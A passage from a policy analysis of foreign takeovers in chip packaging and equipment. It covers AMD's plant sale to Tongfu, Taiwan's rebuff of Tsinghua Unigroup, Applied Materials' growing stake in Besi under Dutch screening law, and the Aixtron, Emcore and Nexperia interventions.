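AMD had already stopped making its own chips, and in 2015 it was short of cash. That October it agreed to sell an 85% stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, and keep the other 15%. The buyer was Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, a Chinese packager now called Tongfu Microelectronics. About 1,700 employees moved with the plants. AMD's *8-K* (2016), a notice to investors, records that the sale closed on 29 April 2016 for about $371 million.

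The contract with Tongfu gave each plant a "non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable license" to the packaging technology that AMD used there, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2015). AMD can use any improvements the plants made during the five-year agreement, but the plants need not explain to AMD how those improvements work. The plants may improve AMD's technology only for their own internal use, which limits Tongfu's right to take it to other factories. This limit is hard to enforce because engineers remember what they have learned when they change sites.

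AMD also promised that for five years it would have the plants package the products they already handled and others on an agreed list. Tongfu gained a demanding customer along with the technology, and it could learn by packaging each new generation of AMD processors. AMD chose two of the five directors on each board, and some decisions required all five to agree.

The national chip fund paid for most of this purchase too. Tongfu bought the plants through two holding companies. It held 50.52% of the upper company, which held 52.37% of the lower one, so Tongfu supplied about 26% of the combined investment (0.5052 × 0.5237) and the fund supplied the other 74%. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* also puts the fund's contribution at roughly three quarters. Narrow majorities at both levels let Tongfu control plants worth $436 million with about $100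 million of its own capital. In November 2016, Tongfu proposed to buy out the fund by issuing new shares to it.

### Wise Road buys UTAC, 2020

Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private equity firm founded in 2016, announced its purchase of UTAC on 23 January 2020 and completed it that August. SemiMedia's *UTAC announced the completion of the sale to Wise Road Capital* (2020) lists UTAC plants in Singapore, Thailand, China, Indonesia and Malaysia. The sellers, the investment firms Affinity Equity Partners and TPG Capital, did not disclose the price, according to MergerLinks' *Wise Road Capital completed the acquisition of UTAC Holdings* (2020). UTAC repaid $665 million of bonds as part of the deal, so the business, including its debt, was probably worth more than that.

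UTAC has little to do with AI processors. A manager told the industry association SEMI that UTAC's Thai operation was one of the largest makers of a flat, inexpensive package for small chips and had many customers in the car industry. Other UTAC plants do more advanced work for phones and consumer goods. Wise Road treated the company as an investment and later considered selling it for around $3 billion, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese PE firm Wise Road Capital weighs sale of chip tester UTAC*.

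Wise Road also bought a majority stake in a packaging-materials business from ASM Pacific Technology in 2020. In 2021 it agreed to buy four plants in mainland China from ASE, as reported in AVCJ's *Wise Road buys semiconductor assets from Taiwan's ASE*. The US Commerce Department has since put Wise Road on its trade blacklist.

### Why CFIUS had so little say

No CFIUS approval of these sales is on the public record. The Jamestown Foundation writes that CFIUS did not review the sale of the AMD plants because the sale counted as a routine restructuring. In its filing, AMD made the sale conditional on "certain government approvals" without naming them.

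The law also did not fit the AMD sale well. The seller was American, but the plants were in China and Malaysia, so Tongfu was not clearly buying a US business. The licence gave a Chinese company American technology but not control over AMD. In 2017 Senator John Cornyn and others proposed to close this gap by letting CFIUS review joint ventures abroad in which an American company contributes critical technology. Large technology companies objected, and Congress left the idea out of the 2018 reform and relied on export controls instead.

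Export controls are a weak substitute for a review in such a case. They can stop further transfers of technical data, but AMD's licence was permanent and staff at the plants already had the knowledge. Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies that do advanced packaging. That rule might now prevent AMD from forming such a joint venture.

STATS ChipPAC had sales staff and a subsidiary in the United States, so CFIUS may have had authority over those operations. JCET's detailed lists of the approvals it needed do not name CFIUS, although they end with a general entry for any other approvals. The American subsidiary was a sales business with no packaging plant, so if CFIUS examined it, the most likely concern would have been the patents. If CFIUS reviewed UTAC, it kept the case confidential.

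CFIUS took a broader view of its authority in 2021, when Wise Road tried to buy Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker, for $1.4 billion. Magnachip had little more in the United States than a Delaware registration and a New York stock listing, according to The Wire China's *Wise Road Capitals Debut* (2022). CFIUS still ordered the parties on 15 June not to complete the deal while it investigated, as *CFIUS Issues Interim Order Blocking Wise Road's Acquisition of Magnachip* reported, and later found risks to national security. Wise Road had completed its purchase of UTAC ten months earlier. The difference is partly explained by the fact that Magnachip designed and made its own chips, but American officials had also become more willing to intervene over slight American connections.

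Chinese packagers can still buy foreign-owned plants inside China. In 2024 JCET agreed to pay about $624 million for 80% of SanDisk's factory in Shanghai, which packages flash memory. JCET's *关于收购晟碟半导体（上海）有限公司80%股权的进展公告* (2024) reports that a district planning office, which was involved because of the factory's land contract, consented to the sale.

### Taiwan keeps Tsinghua Unigroup out

JCET's takeover of STATS ChipPAC excluded the company's Taiwanese businesses. STATS ChipPAC owned 52% of one Taiwanese packager and all of another, and Taiwan restricted Chinese investment in its chip industry. Before the takeover, STATS ChipPAC moved both businesses into a new company and offered its shareholders either shares in that company or cash. Temasek's subsidiary took the shares. Taiwan's Investment Commission approved the separation on 31 March 2015. The Taiwanese businesses agreed to continue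 providing services to their former parent.

A buyer of an American company can usually go ahead unless CFIUS objects, but a mainland Chinese investor in Taiwan needs permission from Taiwan's Investment Commission first, and can invest only in industries that the government has opened. A company registered elsewhere counts as a mainland investor if mainland owners control it or hold more than 30% of it, so JCET could not avoid the rules by bidding through Singapore. In 2015 mainland investors could not invest in chip design, but they could invest in packaging if they did not gain control.

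Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed chip group, designed three offers to fit these limits. It would subscribe to new shares worth 25% of each company:

| Packager | Planned price | Deal announced | Deal abandoned | What Unigroup bought instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powertech | $600 million | October 2015 | January 2017 | Nothing |
| Siliconware (SPIL) | $1.7 billion | December 2015 | April 2016 | 30% of a subsidiary in Suzhou |
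| ChipMOS | $364 million | December 2015 | November 2016 | 48% of a subsidiary in Shanghai |

Unigroup would have had one of Powertech's nine board seats and no say in management or staffing (Taipei Times, 2015). Powertech planned to spend most of Unigroup's money on a new factory for 3D packaging, which stacks chips vertically. ChipMOS's chairman, S.J. Cheng, expected Unigroup's investment to help his company expand its technology and business (Taipei Times, 2015).

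The Investment Commission decided to review the three investments as one case, according to the Taipei Times' *SPIL, ChipMOS back sale to Tsinghua*. This was sensible, because a quarter stake in each of the three packagers would have made Unigroup a major shareholder across the industry, even if any one stake might have seemed harmless. European governments did not look at Focuslight's optics purchases together.

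The deals fell through without the commission rejecting any of them. Tsai Ing-wen, who became president in May 2016, had called mainland investment a "huge threat" to Taiwan's chip industry, according to Caixin Global's *Tsinghua Unit Buys 30% Stake in Taiwan Semiconductor Subsidiary* (2017). Powertech's shareholders had approved its deal for only one year. That approval expired before regulators decided, according to *Chinese tech giant's Taiwan deals unravel as Powertech calls off share pact*. Caixin Global's *Powertech Abandons Planned Stake Sale to Unigroup* (2017) attributed the failure to political resistance. ChipMOS also gave up because of regulatory hurdles, the Taipei Times (2016) reported.

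ASE had bought about a quarter of SPIL in 2015 against the wishes of SPIL's management, and issuing new shares to Unigroup would have diluted ASE's stake. SPIL's board ended the Unigroup agreement on 28 April 2016 (Shen, *SPIL decides to terminate stake deal with Tsinghua Unigroup*), three weeks before Tsai took office. SPIL then agreed to combine with ASE. The new government was not solely responsible for keeping Unigroup out of SPIL, since ASE, a domestic buyer with plenty of money, already wanted to buy it.

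The rules protected plants in Taiwan better than Taiwanese-owned plants elsewhere. ChipMOS sold 55% of its Shanghai subsidiary to a group led by Unigroup for 498 million yuan, about $72 million. SPIL sold Unigroup its stake in the Suzhou subsidiary in November 2017, the same week that China's commerce ministry approved SPIL's merger with ASE. The timing may be a coincidence, but China was in a position to offer approval of the merger in return for the sale.

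Taiwan's caution looks better in hindsight. SPIL now packages AI processors for Nvidia, alongside TSMC. Unigroup was restructured under court supervision in 2021 and 2022, and a consortium led by Wise Road and another Chinese investment firm took it over. If the deal had gone through, a quarter of SPIL might have ended up with owners whom neither SPIL nor the Investment Commission had considered in 2015. But the planned terms gave Unigroup no control over SPIL, so the stake alone would not have given it SPIL's technology.

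### What JCET and Tongfu can package today

By 2024 JCET and Tongfu were the world's third and fourth largest contract packagers, behind ASE and Amkor, with revenues of about $5.0 billion and $3.3 billion. Chinese packagers have also profited from AI. In September 2026 DIGITIMES's *News tagged Tongfu* reported that profits at five listed Chinese packagers had risen by up to 317% in the first half of the year, but cautioned that growth in recurring profits was less widespread. These figures include memory, servers and ordinary chips, so they are poor evidence of how advanced the packages are.

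JCET's most advanced process, XDFOI, joins several chips through layers of fine wiring in organic material and does not necessarily use a silicon interposer. In January 2023 JCET announced that it was shipping XDFOI packages with chips from a 4-nanometre process, in sizes up to about 1,500 square millimetres. XDFOI's wires can be as narrow as 2 micrometres, about the same as in comparable processes at ASE and Amkor, but the wires in TSMC's silicon interposers are several times finer.

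JCET is further behind on package size. Its whole package in 2023 was little more than half as big as the interposer alone in a large AI processor from TSMC. Larger packages are harder to make because silicon, plastic and organic board expand by different amounts when heated, which bends the package and cracks joints. TSMC has since moved to interposers of well over 4,000 square millimetres. JCET has improved too, but it has had fewer large AI processors to practise on. ASE and Amkor get that practice by taking overflow work from TSMC's customers.

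Tongfu packages most of AMD's processors, including server chips that combine several pieces of silicon, and AMD provides about half of Tongfu's revenue. Liang writes in *Tongfu Microelectronics taps AMD synergy to command the AI packaging frontier* that Tongfu made a "significant leap in advanced packaging" by acquiring the plants. But AMD uses TSMC for the most difficult steps in packaging its MI300 AI processors, which are stacking the chips and assembling them on an interposer. Tongfu is developing its own interposer packaging, but its relationship with AMD has not yet made it a substitute for TSMC.

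A third company, SJ Semiconductor, has the most experience with interposers of any Chinese company. SMIC and JCET founded it as a joint venture in November 2014, with SMIC holding 51%, and SMIC sold its stake in 2021. According to an estimate in its listing documents, SJ Semiconductor earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from interposer-type packaging in 2024. It reportedly packages AI processors for Huawei. No foreign government could have reviewed its founding, because two Chinese companies set it up to work in China.

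### How much the purchased plants contributed

The purchases made the Chinese packaging industry larger and better. JCET almost tripled its revenue by buying STATS ChipPAC, and gained engineers in Singapore and South Korea who had served demanding American customers. Tongfu's revenue was more than ten times as high in 2024 as in 2015, largely from work for AMD. Both companies could have bought flip-chip machines without a takeover, but learning to package large processors reliably would have taken years and required a customer willing to tolerate their failures.

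JCET's XDFOI process is also related to the fan-out packaging in which STATS ChipPAC was a leader. JCET developed it after the takeover, so it's reasonable to think the purchased patents and engineers helped. It's harder to say how much, because STATS ChipPAC had itself licensed its best-known fan-out process from the German chipmaker Infineon, and JCET might have obtained a similar licence.

The contribution was smaller for AI processors, because the most important technique was already being done elsewhere when the sales took place. TSMC had been packaging chips on silicon interposers since about 2011. AMD launched a graphics processor called Fiji, the first to use high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, in June 2015, four months before it agreed to sell its plants. UMC of Taiwan made the interposer and ASE assembled the package. AMD sold Tongfu the plants that did its high-volume work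 and continued to buy its most advanced packaging from Taiwan.

Refusing the sales would therefore probably have slowed Chinese packagers in ordinary processors, phones and servers, but delayed Chinese AI processors much less. SJ Semiconductor could still have developed interposer packaging with Huawei as a customer. Chinese packagers would have had fewer experienced engineers to recruit, but they could also have hired from Taiwanese companies with plants on the mainland. AI processors also require advanced processor chips and high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has tried to keep from China through export controls.

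The case for intervention was strongest in the sale of AMD's plants, where a modest condition might have helped. An authority with jurisdiction could have required the technology licence to expire after AMD's five-year purchasing commitment, or to exclude later generations of processors. AMD would still have received its money and avoided the cost of running the plants. For STATS ChipPAC, the simplest remedy was a different buyer, but the company was in debt and losing money, and its main owner had accepted a price below the market price. A government that wanted to prevent a sale to a Chinese buyer would probably have had to find another buyer or cover the losses itself.

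## Besi, 2025 to 2026: American bidders for a Dutch packaging-equipment maker

Makers of packaging machines have become takeover targets too, and American companies are interested in Besi, which is based in Duiven in the Netherlands. Applied Materials, the largest US maker of chip equipment, bought 9% of Besi in April 2025. Its competitor Lam Research later reportedly discussed a takeover, and in October 2026 Applied Materials agreed to raise its stake to about 20%. The Dutch government has to consider the risk that an important European supplier comes under the authority of the United States, an ally with which Europe has serious disputes. Neither company is likely to pass Besi's technology to China.

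### How hybrid bonding works

Most advanced packages still join chips with tiny bumps of solder, which must be spaced apart because molten solder can run together. Hybrid bonding uses no solder, so the connections can be much closer. A square millimetre has room for 625 connections at a spacing of 40 micrometres and 10,000 at 10 micrometres.

The manufacturer covers the face of each chip with a glass-like insulator that has small copper pads set into it. It polishes this surface until it is almost perfectly flat, with the copper a few nanometres below the insulator. A plasma treatment makes the insulator reactive. A machine then lines up a chip with its place on a wafer and presses it down, and the two insulating surfaces stick together at room temperature. An oven heats the wafer to a few hundred degrees. Copper expands more than the insulator, so the facing pads close the gap between them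 and fuse.

Besi's machines align and press the chips. The company's latest prototype places chips to within 50 nanometres, according to Pereira and Saroha's *Why the takeover interest in BESI reflects a broader transformation*, an analysis by the market researcher Yole Group. An error of that size is 1% of the width of a 5-micrometre pad but 10% of the width of a 0.5-micrometre pad, so the machine's accuracy limits how small the pads can become.

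Dust is the other difficulty, because a single speck can hold the surfaces apart over an area much wider than itself. In October 2025 Applied Materials introduced Kinex, a system it developed with Besi to reduce this problem (Applied Materials, 2025). Kinex cleans the chips, aligns and bonds them, and inspects the result without moving them between separate machines (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열*). Applied contributed the surface treatment and Besi the bonding.

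Closer connections carry more data and use less energy. TSMC already uses hybrid bonding to stack chips in AMD's MI300 AI processors and, according to Baystreet.ca's *Applied Materials buys 9% stake in chip equipment supplier BESI*, to stack memory in AMD's X3D processors for PCs. Many other AI processors still don't use it.

The largest new market for hybrid bonding could be high-bandwidth memory. Today's stacks have solder bumps between the layers, which take up height. If each gap is 10 micrometres, removing the gaps from a 20-layer stack saves about 0.2 millimetres, a quarter of the height the current standard allows. Makers could use that room to add layers. But the standards body JEDEC is considering a higher height limit, which would let memory makers keep the cheaper solder process for longer, according to TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonding Leader BESI Reportedly Draws Takeover Interest;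 Lam, Applied Materials Rumored* (2026). The research head of Semes, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, expects memory makers to use hybrid bonding in earnest only from HBM5, a future generation.

### Besi's lead and its rivals

Manufacturers can also bond two whole wafers and cut them up afterwards. This is the more common kind of hybrid bonding, and EV Group of Austria, SÜSS MicroTec and Tokyo Electron make machines for it. However, it attaches some good chips to bad ones. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, joining 12 untested wafers leaves about 28% of the stacks without a bad chip (0.9¹²). Besi's method places single chips on a wafer, so the manufacturer can test them first and combine chips of different sizes.

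Besi is widely regarded as the leader in hybrid bonding. By March 2026 it had received more than 150 orders for its hybrid bonding systems from 18 customers. Pereira and Saroha estimate that the market for bonding single chips to wafers was worth about $275 million in 2025 and will exceed $2.4 billion in 2030. Around 80% of Besi's revenue in 2025 still came from die attach, the broader business of making machines that fix chips in place.

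Besi's lead in hybrid bonding may not last. Hanwha Semitech of South Korea finished its second hybrid bonder in February 2026, and Hanmi, also Korean, planned to show one by the end of the year and open a dedicated factory in 2027. Semes and Singapore's ASMPT are also developing machines. ASML may join them. 권 reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found 27 families of ASML patent applications related to bonding, though ASML has not announced a product.

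Besi is therefore a weaker chokepoint than Zeiss or Cymer. A customer that wants to bond single chips at the highest accuracy has few alternatives today, but many AI processors don't need this yet, and several well-funded companies want to supply the equipment. Besi would quickly become more important if memory makers adopted the process before its rivals were ready.

### From 9% to 20%

Applied Materials and Besi have worked together since 2020. On 14 April 2025 Applied Materials (2025) announced that it had bought 9% of Besi's shares on the stock market. It said that the purchase needed no regulatory approval, that it did not want a seat on Besi's board, and that it had no plans to buy more shares. The purchase made Applied the largest shareholder, ahead of the fund manager BlackRock, according to Reuters' *Applied Materials becomes largest shareholder of advanced packaging firm BESI* (2025).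 Michael Roeg, an analyst at the bank Degroof Petercam, thought Besi's shareholders would assume that Applied eventually wanted the whole company.

Vinn and Crowley reported for Reuters in March 2026, citing people who knew about the talks, that takeover discussions with Besi had begun in mid-2025. The talks paused early in 2026, when President Trump's attempts to gain control of Greenland, a Danish territory, raised tensions between the United States and the European Union. They later resumed. Lam was among the companies that had held discussions, and the sources named Applied as another possible bidder. Besi, then worth about €14 billion, had hired Morgan Stanley to evaluate the approaches. Techzine reported that Besi said publicly only that it was pursuing its strategy as an independent company.

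No takeover bid followed. Applied and Besi widened their cooperation at the start of October 2026 to cover other ways of connecting chips. On 26 October, Applied signed an agreement to raise its stake to about 20%. secwatch.observer's *Applied Materials to lift Besi stake to ~20% via accelerated share purchase* (2026), an automated summary of Applied's filing with the US securities regulator, does not include a price. At Besi's March value, the extra 11% would cost about €1.5 billion. Applied will receive the shares only after a US antitrust waiting period, and the purchase was still pending in early November.

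Applied said it was not considering a full takeover, according to Nieuws.nl's *Besi stijgt op beurs na uitbreiding belang door Applied Materials* (2026). It again said that it would not seek a board seat and that it did not currently intend to raise its stake beyond about 20%, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi* (2026). These statements describe present plans and do not bind the company. In April 2025, Applied also had no plans to buy more shares, but 18 months later it agreed to more than double its stake.

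### How Dutch law treats the stake and a full bid

The Dutch screening act is "country-neutral", as the law firm Stek puts it, so it does not exempt American buyers. For most sensitive technologies, a buyer has to notify the minister of economic affairs only when it gains control, but for "highly sensitive" ones, acquiring a smaller stake also requires notification.

Staatsblad's *Besluit toepassingsbereik sensitieve technologie* (2023), the decree that lists these technologies, classifies semiconductors as highly sensitive and covers companies with their own knowledge of industrial machines for making chips. Besi almost certainly qualifies, because hybrid bonding happens on wafers, in cleanrooms like those used to make chips. A lawyer could still argue that the decree doesn't cover packaging because it comes after chipmaking.

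The act, available in English in UNCTAD's *Investment Safety Assessment Act, mergers and acquisitions* (2022), sets three voting thresholds. A separate rule in Dutch takeover law applies at 30%.

| Applied's share of Besi's votes | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 9%, since April 2025 | No filing |
| 10%, 20% and 25% | A filing on reaching each level, or one filing if a single purchase passes several |
| 30% | Applied must offer to buy all remaining shares |
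| Control, at whatever percentage | A filing |

The Dutch financial regulator's register, AFM's *Applied Materials, Inc* (2025), lists the original stake as 7,303,206 shares, or 9.00% of the votes, just below the level at which Applied would have had to file. Applied could still have had to file if it had agreed with other shareholders to vote together, because the act adds their votes to the buyer's, or if Besi had promised to support its nominees for the board.

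The increase to about 20% crosses the 10% threshold, so Applied should need Dutch clearance. Neither its announcement nor the summary of its filing mentions this clearance, and the only condition they give is the US waiting period. Applied may have obtained clearance beforehand or be seeking it separately. Completing the purchase without it would break the act's standstill rule, which makes buyers wait until the government's investment review bureau has either found no security risk or imposed conditions to address it, according to the law firm LAGRO (2024).

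The minister examines three interests: the continuity of vital services, the protection of critical or strategic knowledge, and the avoidance of "undesirable strategic dependencies" on other countries. Besi runs no vital service, so an American bid would raise questions about knowledge and dependence. The law-firm guide *Netherlands* (de Vries, Oosterhuis and de Goffau, 2025) reports that the bureau has said informally that it will first look for suitable conditions to place on a deal, even when the buyer comes from a country with a different geopolitical agenda. An outright ban on an American buyer therefore seems unlikely.

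Besi also has a protective foundation like ASML's, Stichting Continuïteit BE Semiconductor Industries, with an option to buy preference shares. The screening act exempts such a foundation from review for up to two years after someone announces a public offer. The exemption helps against a sudden bid, but if Applied gradually bought more shares without making an offer, the foundation would apparently have to notify the minister before using its option. The foundation would also have no reason to act if Besi's board welcomed the buyer.

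Applied's stake is another kind of defence because it makes a takeover by anyone else harder. A buyer of a Dutch company needs 95% of the shares to force out the remaining holders. Lam could not reach that level if Applied refused to sell a stake of 20%, or even 9%. A 20% holder also controls more than 20% of the votes cast, since many small shareholders do not vote.

### Is an American owner a risk?

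In *Tough luck for Besi, but in semicon, Goliath always wins*, Raaijmakers (2026), the founder of the trade publication Bits&Chips, argues that Besi lacks the money and engineering strength to compete if ASML enters hybrid bonding. He points to smaller toolmakers that lost to bigger ones, and in a scenario he labels fiction, he imagines Applied abandoning Besi once TSMC has tested a better machine from ASML. In October, Applied instead deepened the partnership. Raaijmakers does not recommend a takeover, and he warns that a buyer at Besi's March valuation might overpay. But if he is right about scale, Besi could benefit from a larger owner, because a customer like TSMC expects a supplier to spend heavily for years before large orders arrive.

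Besi is not currently short of money, however. Techzine reported that its orders rose 43% to €250 million in the last quarter of 2025, and that one customer, presumably Intel, had ordered 26 hybrid bonding systems. Besi is in a much stronger position than Silicon Valley Group was in 2000, or STATS ChipPAC was when Temasek sold it at a discount. Besi and Applied also developed Kinex while Applied owned at most 9% of Besi. Full ownership might speed up later versions, but the two companies did not need it to combine their machines.

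Leakage to China is a poor reason to oppose a takeover by Applied, which has to obey American export controls that are generally stricter than the Dutch ones. US ownership would more likely reduce Besi's sales there. The decree on sensitive technology also gives some support for favoring allied buyers, since one ground for listing a technology is that its presence in the Netherlands "or its allies" is essential. By that standard, moving control of Besi from Duiven to California would do little harm.

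Under the act, strategic dependence is a concern even when it is on an ally, and allies disagree over export rules. The United States has had to press the Dutch government over ASML's sales because it could not simply give ASML orders. If an American company owned Besi, Washington could put much of that pressure on the parent instead. Applied, as a US company, must follow American rules on supporting Chinese chip plants even where Dutch rules are looser. Its engineers could also build more American technology into Besi's machines, which would bring those machines under US export law. In a serious enough trade dispute, Washington could use the same powers against European customers. That is improbable, but the takeover talks paused over Greenland, which suggests that the parties themselves took the political tension seriously.

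Conditions on the takeover would solve only part of this problem. The minister could require Applied to keep Besi's research in Europe and to sell Besi's bonders separately, so that customers can combine them with cleaning machines from Lam or Tokyo Electron. Applied could meet both conditions, but it could not promise to ignore an American export ban, so a government that mainly feared US legal authority would have to refuse the bid. Kinex would remain under American law even then, because half of its technology comes from Applied.

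The Netherlands would be protecting more than Besi's research in Duiven. The company also has important operations in Austria, Switzerland and Malaysia, so Dutch conditions on a deal would have to name those sites to be of much use. A full takeover might also need Austrian approval.

The minister has good reason to accept a 20% stake without a board seat, because it ties a large partner to Besi and leaves the company's management in Dutch hands. A full takeover would add less, since the two companies already cooperate and Besi can pay for its own research. The Netherlands would also lose a control over exports that it could hardly recover. The minister should refuse a takeover unless Besi's finances worsen or a rival overtakes it. But the 20% stake already affects that later choice, because it discourages other bidders, including European ones. A sensible condition now would be a binding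 limit on further purchases, in place of Applied's statement that it currently doesn't intend to buy more shares.

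## Aixtron, Emcore and Nexperia: stopping or undoing a Chinese purchase

If Applied Materials bids for the whole of Besi, the Dutch government can decide before the company changes hands. In other cases, governments have sometimes intervened years after a Chinese buyer took over. Governments used some of their strongest powers on Aixtron, Emcore and Nexperia, at very different times. None of the three is a sole supplier for AI chips. Aixtron makes machines for producing lasers, LEDs and power chips. Emcore's former chip business makes lasers for data links, and Nexperia makes simple parts that often cost a few cents each.

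| Company | Chinese purchase | Intervention | Time since purchase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aixtron | Offer in May 2016 | US presidential order, December 2016 | Purchase not complete | The buyer gave up |
| Emcore's chip business | April 2024 | US presidential order, January 2026 | 20 months | An American company bought it |
| Nexperia | 2018 to 2020 | Dutch ministerial order and court measures, autumn 2025 | About five years | The company split in two |

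### Aixtron: a German company with a Californian unit

Aixtron, based in Herzogenrath in western Germany, makes machines that grow thin crystal layers on wafers. Gases containing a metal such as gallium flow over a hot wafer and break down, leaving a layer of a compound such as gallium nitride. Lasers, LEDs and radar transmitters need such layers, but ordinary processors don't.

In May 2016 a Chinese fund, Fujian Grand Chip, bid for Aixtron through a German company set up for the purpose. Clarke, in *President Obama blocks Chinese bid for Aixtron*, puts the offer at €670 million. Aixtron was losing money, and its share price had dropped after a large Chinese customer, San'an Optoelectronics, cancelled most of an order. The press later reported financial ties between San'an and the bidder.

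The German economy ministry cleared the purchase of Aixtron in September 2016. In October it withdrew the clearance and reopened its review, citing new security information that reportedly came from American intelligence. Germany had never formally prohibited a takeover under its general screening rules, and it did not do so this time because the United States acted first.

CFIUS had jurisdiction because Aixtron owned a subsidiary in California, acquired when it bought the toolmaker Genus in 2005. The subsidiary made roughly 20% of Aixtron's sales, according to Steptoe's *CFIUS History Redux*, and employed 136 of its 713 staff. CFIUS recommended that the parties abandon the deal. They refused, so the case went to President Obama, who prohibited the purchase of the American business on 2 December 2016. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE*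 (Federal Register, 2016), defines that business as the Californian company and everything Aixtron used for its US activities, including US patents and patent applications.

The Treasury argued that the risk lay in the military uses of Aixtron's knowledge as a whole, to which the American unit had contributed. But the order could not prohibit anyone from buying a German company. AIXTRON (2016) pointed out the day after the order that the bidder could still buy Aixtron's shares. In principle, the bidder could have excluded the Californian unit and bought the rest of the company, including most of the engineers.

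The bidder's offer depended on clearance by CFIUS or the president, so it lapsed within days (Semiconductor Today, 2016). The bidder did not make a new offer that excluded the US business. Such an offer would have been less attractive, because the buyer would not have owned the patents it needed to sell machines in the United States. It would also have had to pass the reopened German review. The US power to block the purchase worked partly because the bidder wanted the whole company, and a buyer interested only in the German know-how might have gone ahead.

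The refusal did Aixtron no lasting harm. The company warned at the time that it might have to cut jobs, and in 2017 it sold its Californian unit's memory-chip product line to Eugene Technology of South Korea, with CFIUS's approval. Aixtron's revenue rose from just under €200 million in 2016 to about €630 million in 2023.

The two presidential orders before Aixtron, both described in Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016), undid purchases that were already complete. In 1990 President George H.W. Bush ordered a Chinese state-linked company to give up an aircraft-parts maker, and in 2012 Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a Navy site. Ralls sued, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government had to show Ralls its unclassified evidence and let the company respond, because the order took away property Ralls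 had already acquired.

### Germany starts to refuse

After the Aixtron case and the sale of the robot maker Kuka to a Chinese company in the same year, Germany gave its officials more time for reviews and required more buyers to file. In 2020 it also lowered the standard of proof, so that the ministry had to show only that a purchase would probably impair public order or security, rather than that it posed an actual danger to them.

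GlobalWafers' €4.35 billion bid for Siltronic expired on 31 January 2022. The German ministry said it had too little time to examine the conditions of China's competition approval, which had arrived ten days earlier. The government therefore never had to decide publicly whether a Taiwanese owner was a security risk. GlobalWafers spent the money on new capacity instead, including a wafer factory in Texas.

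Nine months later the German cabinet blocked two Chinese purchases on the same day. One was the €85 million sale of a Dortmund chip factory by Elmos, a maker of car chips, to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese parent. The ministry had earlier indicated to Elmos that it would approve the sale with conditions. The factory used old production methods, so the cabinet was probably more concerned about losing production capacity than secrets. The other was the purchase of ERS, a company near Munich whose equipment controls the temperature of wafers during testing and separates them from their carriers in fan-out packaging. ERS was closer to the AI supply chain than Elmos, though not the only supplier of such equipment.

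Germany refused the first sale before it closed, so Elmos kept running the Dortmund factory and could look for another buyer. The refusal delayed the sale, but Elmos later agreed to sell the factory to Littelfuse, an American company, for about €93 million, slightly more than the first price.

### Emcore: an order twenty months after the sale

Data centres use optical fibre to connect AI processors over longer distances. The light usually comes from indium phosphide lasers, which produce the infrared wavelengths that fibre carries best. Silicon gives off almost no light. Emcore, an American company, made these laser chips in Alhambra, California, but had decided to leave the business. Larger companies such as Coherent and Lumentum also make these lasers.

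On 30 April 2024, Emcore sold the chip business and its wafer factory to HieFo for $2.92 million and the assumption of some liabilities, according to EMCORE (2024). HieFo was a Delaware company that began as a management buyout, according to Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*. Genzao Zhang and Harry Moore founded it. HieFo counted as a foreign buyer despite its American registration because a Chinese citizen controlled it. It filed with CFIUS only after the committee's team for unreported deals had begun to investigate, Semiconductor Today reported.

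President Trump prohibited the purchase on 2 January 2026. The White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, gave HieFo 180 days, until 1 July, to sell everything it had acquired. Until the sale, HieFo needed permission to show outsiders the factory, the products or unpublished technical information, and it had to report to CFIUS every week. CFIUS could inspect the premises and question employees, and it had 30 days to object to a proposed buyer. After the sale, HieFo had to certify that it had handed over or destroyed every copy of the intellectual property. The order exempted HieFo's American directors from the ban on ownership, so they could apparently keep the business themselves.

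CFIUS saw two risks, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026): the owner's access to Emcore's know-how, and the diversion of chip supply away from the United States. The order was better suited to the supply risk, because a new owner can redirect a factory's output. But if HieFo's managers had already worked with the technology at Emcore, forcing them to sell could not remove what they knew. Export controls and trade-secret law apply to that knowledge whoever owns the factory.

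HieFo complied well before the deadline. By 5 March, Semtech, a Californian chip company, had bought it for about $34 million in cash without objection from CFIUS, according to Semiconductor Today's *Semtech expands data-center portfolio by acquiring HieFo for $34m* (2026). The price was almost twelve times what HieFo had paid Emcore, though Semtech bought the whole company, after nearly two years of work and at a time of strong demand for data-centre lasers. Still, HieFo's owners seem to have made a good profit on a purchase that the president prohibited, so the order does little to deter others from skipping a filing.

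The Emcore sale was easy to undo because all the important parts of the business were in California, where American officials could enter the factory. American companies also wanted to buy the business, and it was small enough for a buyer to pay in cash within weeks.

An earlier order has been harder to carry out. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video walls for control rooms, which it had bought in February 2020. Suirui had 120 days to sell, and a dispute over the deadline went to court. Jupiter has nothing to do with AI chips, but the order shows that a CFIUS review can lead to a forced sale more than five years after a purchase. Under the minimum period in the new EU regulation, a European government might no longer have been able to call in an unfiled purchase that old.

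### How Nexperia came under Wingtech's control

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes transistors, diodes and other basic parts by the billion. It was once part of Philips, then of the chipmaker NXP. Chinese buyers met little resistance when they acquired it. In 2017 NXP sold it for $2.75 billion to two Chinese investors, JAC Capital and Wise Road (which later bought the chip packager UTAC). Wingtech, a Chinese company that assembled phones, then bought Nexperia in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

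In two later cases, Nexperia was the buyer. Britain made it sell the Newport chip factory in Wales, while the Netherlands reviewed and allowed its takeover of Nowi, a Dutch start-up. Dutch officials could not review Wingtech's earlier purchase of Nexperia, for the same reason that they could not review the original sale of Anteryon.

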